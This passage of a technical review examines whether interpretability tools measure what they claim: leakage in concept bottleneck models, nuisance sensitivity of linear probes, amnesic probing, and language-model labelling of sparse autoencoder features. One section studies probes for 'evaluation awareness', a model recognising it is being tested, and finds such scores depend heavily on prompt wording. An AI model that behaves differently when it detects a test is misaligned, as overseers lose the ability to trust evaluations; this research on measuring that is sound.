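Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that sequential training can leak information too. They trained a predictor to report whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using a collection that contained neither. Because the true answer was always no, these concepts could not help to tell odd digits from even ones, and a decision layer should have been right 50 per cent of the time. It was right 69 per cent of the time, although the predictor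 had never been trained to tell odd from even. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a predicted probability depends on how far a picture lies from the concept's boundary, so it preserves some information about the picture's appearance.

They also made up meaningless concepts by drawing random boundaries through the pixel data and recording which side each picture fell on. With 100 such concepts, a decision layer distinguished odd from even numbers with 92.4 per cent accuracy when given predicted probabilities, and 78.3 per cent when given yes-or-no values. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the concepts in a long list are relevant to the decision.

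### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define a leakage score for each concept. Let *c* be the concept's true value, *ĉ* its readout and *y* the final class. The score is

*max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))*

Here *H(y)* is the uncertainty about the class, and *I* is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If crows and ravens are equally common in the example above, knowing the true wing colour does not help identify the bird, but knowing the readout identifies it with certainty, so the score is 1. A second score makes a similar comparison between pairs of concepts.

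Parisini and colleagues compared two models on pictures of coloured shapes. Both had 100 per cent accuracy on the concepts and on the task. When every predicted concept was replaced with its true value, one model matched the accuracy of a decision layer trained on true concepts, while the other was 67 percentage points less accurate. The second model also had higher leakage scores, a difference that ordinary accuracy did not show.

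Across many models, the concept-to-class score correlated with this kind of loss at 0.72 on birds and 0.49 on skin lesions. Removing a large share of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of the 15 model types tested. Raising *λ* reduced leakage but did not eliminate it.

The score subtracts one total from another, so it can miss flaws that cancel out. A poor "black wings" unit might lose some information about wings and gain the same amount about species, and its score would be zero. The estimation method also matters. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tested another information-based measure, mainly on synthetic data, and found that its stability depended on the classifier used to estimate it.

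### Which part of the picture a concept depends on

A leakage score compares readouts with labels and does not measure which part of the picture a readout depends on. Margeloiu and colleagues made heatmaps of the pixels that influenced bird concepts in pictures where the models had predicted those concepts correctly. The heatmaps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" did not highlight the legs. This happened with both joint and independent training, though they caution that heatmap methods may not suit bottleneck models.

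This may be partly because the labels are assigned by species. A bird whose legs are out of view still has a leg-colour label, which the predictor can learn only from the rest of the picture.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested this dependence more directly. A concept predictor respects *locality* if it relies only on the features needed to determine the concept, such as the pixels of the wing for wing colour. In one test, they altered the image outside the relevant region to change the readout as much as possible. In another, they looked for the largest difference in readout between pictures with the same concept label. They also masked the relevant region and, separately, regions belonging to other concepts. Masking the wing should change a "wing colour" readout, but masking the beak should not.

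Researchers found that many models in use violate locality because the predictors cannot always distinguish between concepts. Of the three tests, the masking test gives the clearest discriminant evidence. Comparing pictures with the same label also penalises ordinary mistakes, since one badly misread photograph can produce a large difference. Passing the masking test would still not rule out other labels, because a unit that depends only on the wing could be tracking its pattern instead of its colour.

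Koh and colleagues had already tested the effect of one irrelevant feature, the background. They pasted each species onto its own type of scenery for training, then shuffled the scenery for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7 per cent of the birds, and the joint bottleneck still misidentified 48.2 per cent. The bottleneck relied less on the background because several species share each attribute, so each attribute appeared against several backgrounds during training.

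### Correction by an expert

Koh and colleagues proposed that an expert could correct a concept and let the decision layer recalculate its answer. They simulated this by replacing predicted concept values with the true ones. Correcting two X-ray findings reduced the error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model trained with a very small *λ*, corrections slightly increased the error.

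Parisini and colleagues treat a poor response to correction as a reliable sign of leakage, but they do not treat a good response as proof that there is none. Correction overwrites the predictor's readout with true values, so it tests how the decision layer responds to those values, not what the readout normally contains.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes a network trained only to name the right bird species, with no objective that tied its units to concepts. This was also its only objective when 22 of its units were overwritten with the true values of 22 bird attributes. Replacing those units' values with the true ones then improved its answers. Yet its own readouts of the attributes ranked a bird with the attribute above one without it only 81 per cent of the time, compared with about 94 per cent for an ordinary bottleneck and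 50 per cent for guessing.

In practice, an expert will correct only a few concepts. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) trained bird models on 80 different sets of 50 attributes and corrected the attributes in 512 random orders. In the models trained to do well once every attribute was correct, 91.2 per cent of the orders at some point raised the average error above its level with no corrections. Adding a penalty for corrections that increased the error reduced this to 51.4 per cent. Both percentages count even tiny increases, so they understate the penalty's benefit. The average size of the worst increase fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004.

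Correction is easier to test in reinforcement learning because a simulator can supply the true values at every step. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes bottleneck policies for teams of agents and tests for leakage by replacing each agent's concept estimates with the true values. It also compares joint with sequential training to check that the joint policies do not succeed by "hacking" their estimates. The digit experiment weakens that comparison because sequential training can also leak. Correction also would not reveal a policy that relies on the wrong concept, as in Pong, where the value for the opponent's paddle was already correct.

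### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1, so the crow and the raven both get 1. Parisini and colleagues found leakage scores close to zero when they combined rounding with independent training. The loss in accuracy depends on how much the named concepts leave out. Espinosa Zarlenga used an independently trained model as a low-leakage baseline, and it correctly identified 47.6 per cent of the birds when given only 22 attributes.

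Rounding a concept unit's output to yes or no also does not establish what the unit measures. A unit that recognised the species and returned its usual wing colour would have perfect accuracy and no leakage. Changing the wing colour in a photograph and checking whether the output changes would reveal this.

Another remedy adds a *side channel*, a set of unnamed units that carry the missing information to the decision layer alongside the concepts. With 500 such units, and training that rewarded right answers after correction, Espinosa Zarlenga's model identified 73.3 per cent of the birds. Its concept predictions were almost as accurate as the baseline's. On average, 4.3 of the five largest decision weights for each species matched the baseline's, about the same as the 4.5 that matched between two baselines trained from different starting points.

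Espinosa Zarlenga argues that any explanation is partial when the concepts are incomplete, so one may as well use the more accurate model. This is a reasonable case for using the model, but its explanations are weaker because much of the 26-point gain comes from information outside the named attributes. A list of attributes will not explain the answers that depend on that information. The five largest weights are also a poor guide to the combined effect of hundreds of smaller ones.

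Information about unnamed concepts may not stay in the side channel. Mahinpei and colleagues left one of three independent concepts unnamed and added a spare unit for it. The spare unit did not reliably learn the missing concept, and the two named units still ranked examples by that concept correctly 68 and 69 per cent of the time.

A third approach penalises leakage during training. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) limits how much information the concepts keep about the picture while preserving their information about the class. It reports less leakage and higher class accuracy in six families of models on three image collections. The evidence for reduced leakage is less certain, because Parisini and colleagues had criticised two of its measures. One gave substantial scores to models that could not leak, and the other tended to fall as leakage rose.

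Training on true values, as Verghese and colleagues did, also has little effect on accuracy. Their models identified 78.1 per cent of the birds with both penalties and 77.9 per cent with neither, while the mean squared error of the concept predictions rose slightly, from 0.141 to 0.146. The training makes the decision layer respond better to corrections, but it does not show that an uncorrected "black wings" readout depends on the wings.

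### A fixed path to the decision

Koh and colleagues defend bottlenecks by pointing out that, without a side channel, the picture can affect the decision only through the concept readouts. Anyone can change a readout and see exactly how the decision changes. This largely establishes that the model uses its readouts.

The design does not ensure that a unit measures the finding it is named after, because the decision layer receives only numbers. In Margeloiu and colleagues' jointly trained models, each with one finding, the error in the severity grade was between 0.44 and 0.50 whichever finding the unit was named after, although the true findings differed much more in how well they predicted the grade. One would expect this if each unit had largely become a severity score. An explanation that such a model gave a high grade "because of bone spurs" would identify the right unit, but a radiologist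 might find no bone spurs on the X-ray.

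## Sentiment, occupation and gender in language model probes

A "black wings" unit could classify every bird correctly while its exact value depended on the species. The service probe that also reflects opinions of the food has the same fault, and Klein, in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, uses a simple formula to show why perfect accuracy cannot rule it out. Let *T* be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it complains about it, and let *N* be the same for the food. One probe returns *T*, and another returns *T + αN*, where *α* is between 0 and 1.

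With *α* = 0.8, the second probe gives 1.8 to a review that praises both, 1.0 to one that praises only the service, 0.8 to one that praises only the food, and 0 to one that praises neither. Every review that praises the service scores higher than every review that doesn't. Researchers usually measure a probe's accuracy by its *AUROC*, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, and both probes have an AUROC of 1. But changing only whether a review praises the food would change the second probe's score by 0.8 and leave the first's the same.

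### Control tasks and concept removal

Researchers had already developed several checks on probes, each for a different problem. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested whether a probe had found grammar in a model's activity or had learned the task from its training labels. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict those tags. A probe could succeed at this *control task* only by memorising which tag went with which word.

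A linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the real tags right and 71.2 per cent of the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real tags, and since the probe could memorise most of the random ones, its high score on the real tags was weak evidence about ELMo. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags may be a poor comparison for natural language, because the best way to predict them is pure memorisation.

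A control task would not reveal that the probe mixes opinions about the service with opinions about the food. The review contains both, so a simple linear probe can pick them up without memorising anything.

*Amnesic probing* tests whether a network uses the information a probe can read. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues applied it to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the probe's directions from BERT's activity, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common class. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words.

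Removing information about broad parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7 per cent. A probe could also detect the beginnings of phrases with 85 per cent accuracy, against 59 per cent for always guessing the more common answer, but removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. The probe's high accuracy therefore did not show that this part of the network used the property.

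Amnesic probing can show that a model uses a property only if it removes that property without damaging anything else. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for words' grammatical roles. With the original method, which removed hundreds of directions, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. A newer method computes one direction per class from the average activity, so it removed only 41 for grammatical roles. Accuracy then fell to 79.5 per cent, compared with 94.0 per cent for random directions, which is much clearer evidence that BERT uses the roles.

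*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores interventions on completeness (how fully they change the target property) and selectivity (how well they preserve other properties). It combines the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. An intervention that did nothing would be perfectly selective but would score poorly overall.

### Why probes pick up correlated attributes

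Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use the words about food even if the words about service are enough to predict every label. Many linear classifiers tend towards the boundary with the largest *margin*, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Using a correlated attribute can widen the margin even if it cannot improve accuracy.

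For example, suppose a model stores the opinion of the service as one number and the opinion of the food as another. Four invented reviews have the values (1, 1), (−1, −1), (3, −1) and (−3, 1), with service first. The reviewers whose two opinions differ feel strongly about the service. A probe that uses only the service number classifies all four reviews correctly with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both numbers equally also classifies them all correctly, with a margin of √2, or about 1.41. This is the largest margin possible here, so a training method that maximises the margin would produce a "service" probe that gives food equal weight.

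This also undermines amnesic probing, because removing what such a probe detects also removes some of the food opinion. Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers that did not use a given concept, then applied Elazar and colleagues' removal method to that concept, which should have left accuracy unchanged. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the removed concept was sentence length. After enough rounds of removal, accuracy fell to chance. In a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, removing the presence of negation words had the same result whenever negation and contradiction were correlated. An analyst would have wrongly concluded that both classifiers used the removed concept.

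The correlation needed to degrade a probe varies. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained probes for sentiment, subject area, voice and tense on artificial sentences. They found that the probes performed well until the correlation between two concepts in the training data passed about 0.5.

### Four concepts and their nuisances

Klein measured how much equally accurate probes differ in their dependence on a nuisance. The experiments used two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and four pairs of concept and nuisance:

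- praise of the service in restaurant reviews, with praise of the food as the nuisance
- whether a short biography describes a surgeon or a nurse, with the person's gender as the nuisance
- negative opinion in Amazon product reviews, with negation words such as "not" as the nuisance
- negative opinion in the same collection of reviews, with first-person words such as "I" as the nuisance

Klein averaged the model's activity over all the words in each text at seven depths and fitted three kinds of linear readout. These were the difference between the two classes' average activity, logistic regression, and partial least squares, which finds a few directions that vary together with the label. With different settings, this produced 70 readouts per pair.

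The training texts were chosen so that the nuisance agreed with the concept in 50, 70 or 90 per cent of cases. At 90 per cent, nine in ten surgeons were men and nine in ten nurses were women, close to the 85 and 91 per cent in the original biographies. A 90 per cent agreement between first-person words and sentiment is artificial, because these words appear about equally often in positive and negative Amazon reviews.

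### Measuring dependence on a nuisance

One of Klein's measures, called leakage, holds the concept fixed and checks whether the score still reveals the nuisance. Let *A₁* be the AUROC for telling texts with the nuisance from texts without it, using only texts where *T* = 1, and let *A₀* be the same for *T* = 0. Then

*leakage = ½(|A₀ − 0.5| + |A₁ − 0.5|)*

A second measure, conflict, is the AUROC for the concept using only texts where the concept and the nuisance disagree, such as male nurses and female surgeons. The third needs edited texts. If *x* is a text and *x′* is the same text with only the nuisance changed, then

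*sensitivity = average of [s(x′) − s(x)] / Δ*

Here *s* is the probe's score and *Δ* is the gap between the two classes' average scores when the concept and nuisance are uncorrelated. A change counts as positive if it matches the direction of the training correlation, such as a higher service score after the food improves. A sensitivity of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the class would.

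The measures can disagree. For the invented probe *T + 0.8N*, leakage has its maximum value of 0.5, but it would also be 0.5 for *T + 0.01N*, because leakage depends on the order of the scores, not the distances between them. Conflict has its best value, 1, because praise of the service alone (1.0) scores higher than praise of the food alone (0.8). Only sensitivity equals 0.8, the weight on *N*. Real scores are noisy, so a gap of only 0.2 would produce some errors and lower the conflict score.

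### Edited reviews and placebo edits

The restaurant edits came from *CEBaB*, a dataset that Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) built to test explanations of language models. They asked people to rewrite real reviews as if one aspect of the meal had been different. For example, an edit might change the lobster from excellent to terrible but keep the excellent decor and the rude waiter. Five other people then labelled each text. The researchers started with 2,299 reviews and ended with 15,089 texts.

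Abraham and colleagues used edited reviews to check whether explanation methods, including a version of TCAV, could predict how a model's rating would change after an edit. Most of the methods did no better than comparing the model's ratings of the original review and an unrelated review with the same combination of opinions as the edited one.

For the other pairs, Klein used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to make the edits. In biographies, it swapped pronouns, first names and words such as "husband". In product reviews, it replaced phrases without changing the opinion, so "doesn't work" might become "fails". Two language models then judged each pair of texts without being told which was the original or what the edit was meant to change. Klein kept a pair only if both judges accepted it. They accepted 93 per cent of the gender edits, 68 per cent of the first-person edits, 58 per cent of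 the negation edits and 41 per cent of the food edits.

*Placebo edits* replaced neutral words with synonyms, changing neither the concept nor the nuisance. They measure how much rewording alone changes a score. The median change was between 0.01 and 0.06 of the class gap. People had rewritten the restaurant reviews more heavily than the placebo edits did, so the placebos may understate the effect of rewording for those reviews.

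### Equally accurate probes with different sensitivities

The table shows results for training data with 90 per cent agreement. It includes only readouts whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best readout's, within a margin of 0.01.

| Concept | Edited nuisance | Equivalent readouts, Qwen | Sensitivity, Qwen | Equivalent readouts, Gemma | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise of service | Praise of food | 9 | 0.54–0.83 | 8 | 0.25–0.63 |
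| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 65 | 0.09–0.42 | 61 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative opinion | First person | 27 | 0.11–0.22 | 49 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative opinion | Negation | 45 | 0.03–0.12 | 60 | 0.02–0.11 |

The best service probe on Qwen had an AUROC of 0.966, which most researchers would accept as good evidence for the label. Yet among the nine equivalent probes, changing only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54 to 83 per cent of the gap between good and bad service. For occupation, 65 of the 70 readouts on Qwen were about equally accurate, but some were more than four times as sensitive to gender as others.

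Accuracy was also a poor guide to sensitivity when Klein ranked all the reasonably accurate readouts. The rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 for restaurant reviews on Gemma to +0.38 for biographies on Gemma. Choosing the most accurate probe would therefore tend to reduce the nuisance's influence in the first case and increase it in the second. This may be because the test texts had the same 90 per cent agreement as the training texts, so using gender could sometimes help a probe predict occupation.

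Unlike negation, first-person words do not naturally accompany negative reviews. Yet under the same artificial correlation, the median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for first person and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. The correlation in the probe's training data mattered, not the one in ordinary reviews. A researcher who checks only for nuisances that seem related to the concept could therefore miss one that is common in the training examples, such as grass in pictures of dogs.

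Klein also compared toxic online comments with comments that mention Muslims or LGBTQ people. The judges rejected most edits that swapped one group for another, often because the swap changed what the comment claimed about the group. The conflict measure, which needs no edits, was between 0.29 and 0.43 for the most accurate toxicity probes. These probes gave a harmless comment that mentioned one of the groups a higher score than a toxic comment that mentioned neither in 57 to 71 per cent of pairs.

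### Why responding to the target is not enough

Klein also tested edits to the restaurant reviews that changed only the service. The most accurate probes all responded fully, moving by 0.84 to 1.19 of the class gap. But their sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89 across the two models and the different training correlations.

This follows from the formula *T + αN*. Changing *T* from 0 to 1 raises the score by 1 whatever the value of *α*, so the edit cannot show how much the food contributes. Service does cause variation in the score, so even a probe with a large *α* appears to satisfy Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden's causal definition of validity. Attributing a review's high score to its praise of the service also requires evidence that the food did not raise the score.

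### Balanced data, better selection and erasure

When Klein trained the probes on data in which the concept and the nuisance were uncorrelated, most of the systematic effect disappeared. For biographies and both Amazon pairs, the sensitivity of the most accurate readouts was within 0.08 of zero. Service probes on Qwen still had sensitivities between 0.02 and 0.28.

Averages also hid changes in the scores of individual reviews. On Qwen, the median sensitivity of the service probes was 0.07 after balanced training, but the median absolute change was 0.25, because some scores rose and others fell when the food improved. An explanation of one review can therefore be wrong even if the probe has almost no bias on average.

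Some of the remaining dependence arises because the model represents service and food along overlapping directions. Suppose that better service adds a vector *u* to the model's activity and better food adds a vector *v*. A probe that uses the difference between the average activity for good and bad service measures activity along *u*. Changing the food then moves its score by *u · v*, compared with *u · u* for changing the service. If the vectors have equal length, the probe's sensitivity to food relative to service is the cosine of the angle between them, even with perfectly balanced data. Klein estimated this cosine at 0.65 to 0.83. The overlap affected the logistic probes much less, because they could learn a direction that avoids some of it.

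Klein also tested other ways to choose a probe when balanced data is unavailable. Each required labels for the nuisance but no edited texts. One method picked the probe with the highest conflict score on a separate set of texts. Another added *nuisance-erased* probes to the candidates. To make these, Klein calculated the average difference the nuisance makes within each class, removed those directions from the activity, and trained a logistic probe on what was left.

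The table gives the sensitivity of the chosen probe on Qwen after training with 90 per cent agreement.

| Concept and nuisance | Most accurate | Highest conflict score | Highest conflict score, erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Occupation and gender | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Opinion and first person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Opinion and negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

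Erasure improved the probes, and their AUROC was on average at most 0.007 lower than that of the most accurate probes. Choosing probes by low leakage was less reliable and made them more sensitive to negation, perhaps because leakage does not measure the size of an effect.

After erasure, the service probe's output still shifted by a third of the class gap when the food changed. Erasure removes only an average linear difference. With 2,000 training texts and 90 per cent agreement between food and service, each combination that breaks the correlation has about 100 examples for estimating that difference.

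### Limits of the edits and measures

Klein's results cover only the named nuisances, two for the Amazon reviews and one each for the restaurant reviews and the biographies. A service probe that didn't respond to food might still respond to the review's length or the meal's price.

The edits also depend heavily on language models. One of the judges, gpt-oss-120b, had written the gender and Amazon edits. Only the restaurant reviews had human labels. There, 94 per cent of the accepted pairs were correct, compared with 83 per cent of all pairs. Klein also planted errors in accepted edits. Both judges passed at most 10 per cent of the edits in which the opinion had been reversed, and up to 18 per cent of those in which it had become stronger or weaker. Two other language models checked a sample of accepted negation edits; one rated 12 per cent of them wrong and the other 22 per cent. Removing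 a negation can make an opinion stronger, as when "not good" becomes "bad", so some of the measured sensitivity to negation may be a correct response to a changed opinion.

All the readouts were linear, so the results may not carry over to probes with hidden layers or to sparse autoencoder features. Klein's measures also describe only what the score tracks in the text, not whether the language model uses that information.

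### The prompts used to build a probe

Researchers often record a model's activity for a concept using prompts that should elicit it, but the wording of those prompts can confound the measurement. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied this problem for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually subtract the average activity on prompts that describe ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce a test. They then score each model by how well the resulting direction separates new examples, and compare models of different sizes.

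Noël wrote six announcements of a test and six descriptions of ordinary use, then built a direction from each of the 36 possible pairs, using the same task text for every pair. Directions built from the same pair but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions built from different pairs had a similarity of only 0.37. The method would have looked nearly perfect if Noël had tested its reliability only by changing the tasks.

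The choice of prompts determined whether larger models appeared more or less aware. One prompt announced that human supervisors were watching a trial. When Noël contrasted it with a description of an agent halfway through a job, measured awareness rose with size across four Qwen2.5 models, with a correlation of 0.94. When he contrasted it with a private everyday chat, the correlation was −0.82. The second contrast separates supervision from privacy as well as test from non-test. Of the 36 prompt pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one.

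Noël then estimated how reliably such scores can rank models. If *k* is the number of prompt pairs and *n* the number of sets of test items, the reliability is

*M / (M + P/k + I/n + R/kn)*

*M* is the variance due to real differences between models. *P* and *I* are the variances from models responding differently to different prompts and items, and *R* is the remainder. With one prompt pair and one set of items, the reliability was 0.018. Such scores could correlate at no more than about 0.13, the square root of the reliability, with any fixed attribute of the models. Unlimited items would raise the reliability only to 0.021, while unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.541. These figures are rough because they come from four models, but single-prompt scores were also unreliable in two other model families.

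The test examples were also flawed, because one class consisted of multiple-choice questions and the other of real user requests. A classifier that only counted words could separate the two with an AUROC of 0.993. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) partly controlled prompt format and likewise found that the probes mostly tracked the benchmark's structure.

A probe's meaning can also change during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. Representations of facts unrelated to the conversation mostly stayed the same, so a researcher who checked a factuality probe only on general knowledge could miss the change.

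## Automatically labelled features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of unnamed units, usually called *features*. These are too many to name by hand, so researchers generally have a language model write the labels. This lets researchers find concepts that nobody thought to look for, but it means that no one has defined the construct before measurement begins.

### The autoencoder and its training loss

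Let *h* be the list of numbers that makes up a language model's internal activity at one word of a text. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, describe the autoencoder in two steps. An *encoder* turns *h* into a longer list of feature activations *z*, and a *decoder* uses *z* to build an approximation of the original activity, *ĥ*:

*z = σ(Wh + b)*

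*ĥ = Dz + c*

Training sets the weights *W* and *D* and the offsets *b* and *c*. The function *σ* allows no negative activations and sets most of them to zero, in some designs by keeping only the *K* largest. Each feature has its own column in *D*, called its *decoder vector*, which is the pattern of activity that the feature adds to the approximation. Training minimises

*‖h − ĥ‖² + αR(z)*

The left-hand term is the approximation error. *R(z)* is a penalty on activations, such as their sum, and *α* sets its weight. Designs that keep only the *K* largest activations can omit the penalty.

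This loss does not depend on what the features mean. In an invented example, every complaint about a restaurant produces the activity (3, 4). A "restaurant" feature with decoder vector (1, 0) and a "complaint" feature with decoder vector (0, 1) can rebuild this exactly, with activations of 3 and 4. So can a single "restaurant complaint" feature with decoder vector (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 5. The activations sum to 7 with two features and 5 with one, so the penalty is lower for the single feature. The "complaint" feature then stays at zero for restaurant complaints, although anyone reading its label would expect it to activate.

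### Labels written by a language model

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) outlines the usual labelling procedure. One language model receives a few passages on which a feature is highly active and writes a short label describing what they have in common. Another model, the judge, receives this label and some new passages, and predicts how active the feature will be on them. The label's score depends on how well these predictions match the feature's recorded activations.

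Without the new passages, the procedure would be circular. *Case Study*, an unsigned web page that assesses autoencoder features against several standards of validity, points out that a feature's top passages cannot confirm a label derived from them. A language model can find a common theme in almost any set of passages. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a finding that even features from autoencoders trained on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing, can receive plausible labels.

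Scoring a label on new text avoids the circularity because the label can now fail, but the score depends heavily on how researchers choose that text. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds to two unrelated subjects, Socrates and Los Angeles, and is active on only 0.01 per cent of words. A random sample of 1,000 words would contain 0.1 active words on average. The incomplete label "Socrates" would therefore usually get a perfect score, as would any other label that led the judge to answer "inactive" every time. If half the test passages were active, split evenly between the two subjects, the same label would be right only 75 per cent of the time.

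In Zhang and Wang's own test, the judge sees three passages with low, medium and high activation and must put them in order. Guessing would succeed one time in six. They tested features from more than 600 autoencoders and, in each one, separated out the quarter of features with the largest share of total activation. The judge ordered the passages correctly 61.8 per cent of the time for these features and 64.1 per cent for the rest. The difference is small, but an explanation based on active features will include the less predictable ones most often.

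New passages from the same collection of text also preserve its correlations. If nearly all the complaints in a collection are about restaurants, and nearly all the restaurant reviews are complaints, a feature that responds to restaurants can appear to be a "complaint" feature even on new passages. To detect the error, a researcher would have to include complaints about other things and favourable restaurant reviews. The probe for praise of service had the same fault when it partly measured praise of the food.

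### Missed instances and false alarms

A label can be wrong in two ways that look the same in a feature's strongest examples. Suppose a collection of 10,000 passages contains 100 complaints, and two features both have the label "complaint":

| Feature | Passages on which it is active | Complaints among them | Complaints missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| B | 500 | 100 | 0 |

If feature B is most active on complaints, the top 15 passages for both features will all be complaints, which gives the labelling model no basis for describing the features differently. But an explanation that uses feature B's activity as evidence of a complaint will be wrong in 400 of 500 cases, and one that uses feature A's inactivity as evidence of no complaint will miss 80 of the 100 complaints.

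Scoring on new text reliably detects only one of these faults. Suppose the judge receives 20 active and 20 inactive passages for each feature and predicts that the feature is active whenever a passage is a complaint. For feature B, only about 4 of the active passages will be complaints, so the judge will be right 24 times out of 40, or 60 per cent. For feature A, all 20 active passages will be complaints, and fewer than 1 per cent of inactive passages are. The score will therefore be close to 100 per cent, even though the feature is inactive on four complaints in five.

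In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) developed a test for the fault in feature A. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature and asked it to write 10 similar ones. The feature's *sensitivity* was the proportion of new passages that activated it. They didn't give the model a label for the feature, so a bad description couldn't lower the measured sensitivity. In early trials, including a machine-written description made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the descriptions were too general.

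They applied the test to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but of 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9 in the usual test, 82 responded to no more than half of the new passages, and 23 to no more than a fifth. To check that the new passages were fair tests, people compared 62 that had not activated a feature with passages that had. They rated 79 per cent of the non-activating passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of real activating passages.

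These 82 features are only 6 per cent of the well-labelled ones, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded 79 per cent of the features they sampled. Some were active too rarely to supply 15 examples, and others did not respond reliably to shortened versions of their own examples. The result therefore applies to the features that were easiest to study. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders grew larger in all seven designs tested. One known cause is *feature absorption*, in which a feature for "maths" stays inactive on algebra because a more specific "algebra" feature activates instead. The "complaint" feature in the earlier example fails on restaurant complaints for the same reason.

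Low sensitivity may be a fault of the label, since the feature might respond consistently to something narrower than people notice in the examples. A narrower label would then solve the problem, if someone could work out what it should be.

### Human annotations and edited pictures

Another way to avoid this circularity is to compare features with labels that people wrote for a different purpose. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for image-processing networks in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 features and matched the features to human annotations of bird attributes and everyday objects. Because an autoencoder may split a concept across features, they allowed up to three features to represent one annotation and counted the concept as present if any of them was active.

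They then tested the matches on pairs of pictures that differed in one respect. For example, an image generator changed a bird's breast from plain to spotted or removed an umbrella from a street scene. The researchers checked the edits by hand. Features matched to "spotted breast" should become active more often after the first edit, and those matched to "umbrella" less often after the second.

Autoencoders that agreed well with the annotations did not always respond correctly to the edits. For bird attributes, one common design agreed better with the annotations as the number of features rose to 2,048, but its response to the edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. In two other designs, the two measures rose and fell together. For everyday objects, autoencoders that agreed better with the annotations were no more likely to respond correctly to the edits.

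A larger autoencoder has more features to compare with each annotation, so some will match by chance or because they respond to a background that often appears with the annotated concept. Klotz and colleagues subtracted the agreement achieved by an untrained autoencoder of the same size, which corrects for chance but not for shared backgrounds. For example, a feature that responds to rain could match "umbrella" very well in ordinary photographs, but it would stay active if the umbrella were removed from a picture of a rainy street.

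### Four concepts, many features

Agreement with one concept is weak evidence about whether a feature also tracks others. Mueller and colleagues could check whether features tracked several concepts because they knew the sentiment, subject area, tense and voice (active or passive) of all their artificial sentences. They trained several kinds of autoencoder on the activity of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and measured how well each feature predicted each property.

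Most features were informative about only one property, which is evidence of discriminant validity. But each property was spread over many features. The accuracy of a probe restricted to a few features generally stopped improving at about ten features. A single feature labelled "positive sentiment" might therefore respond only to positive sentiment and still carry only part of what the network represents about it. Probes trained on the labels also recovered the properties considerably better than the best single features, so Mueller and colleagues recommend probes when a researcher already knows which concept to look for.

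They then tested how well the features could control these properties. For each value of a property, such as "science" or "past tense", they took the feature that correlated with it best and set that feature to five times its highest activation in the training data. They measured the effects with probes on the network's last layer. They defined *selectivity* as the size of the change in the intended value divided by the sum of the changes in the values of the other properties.

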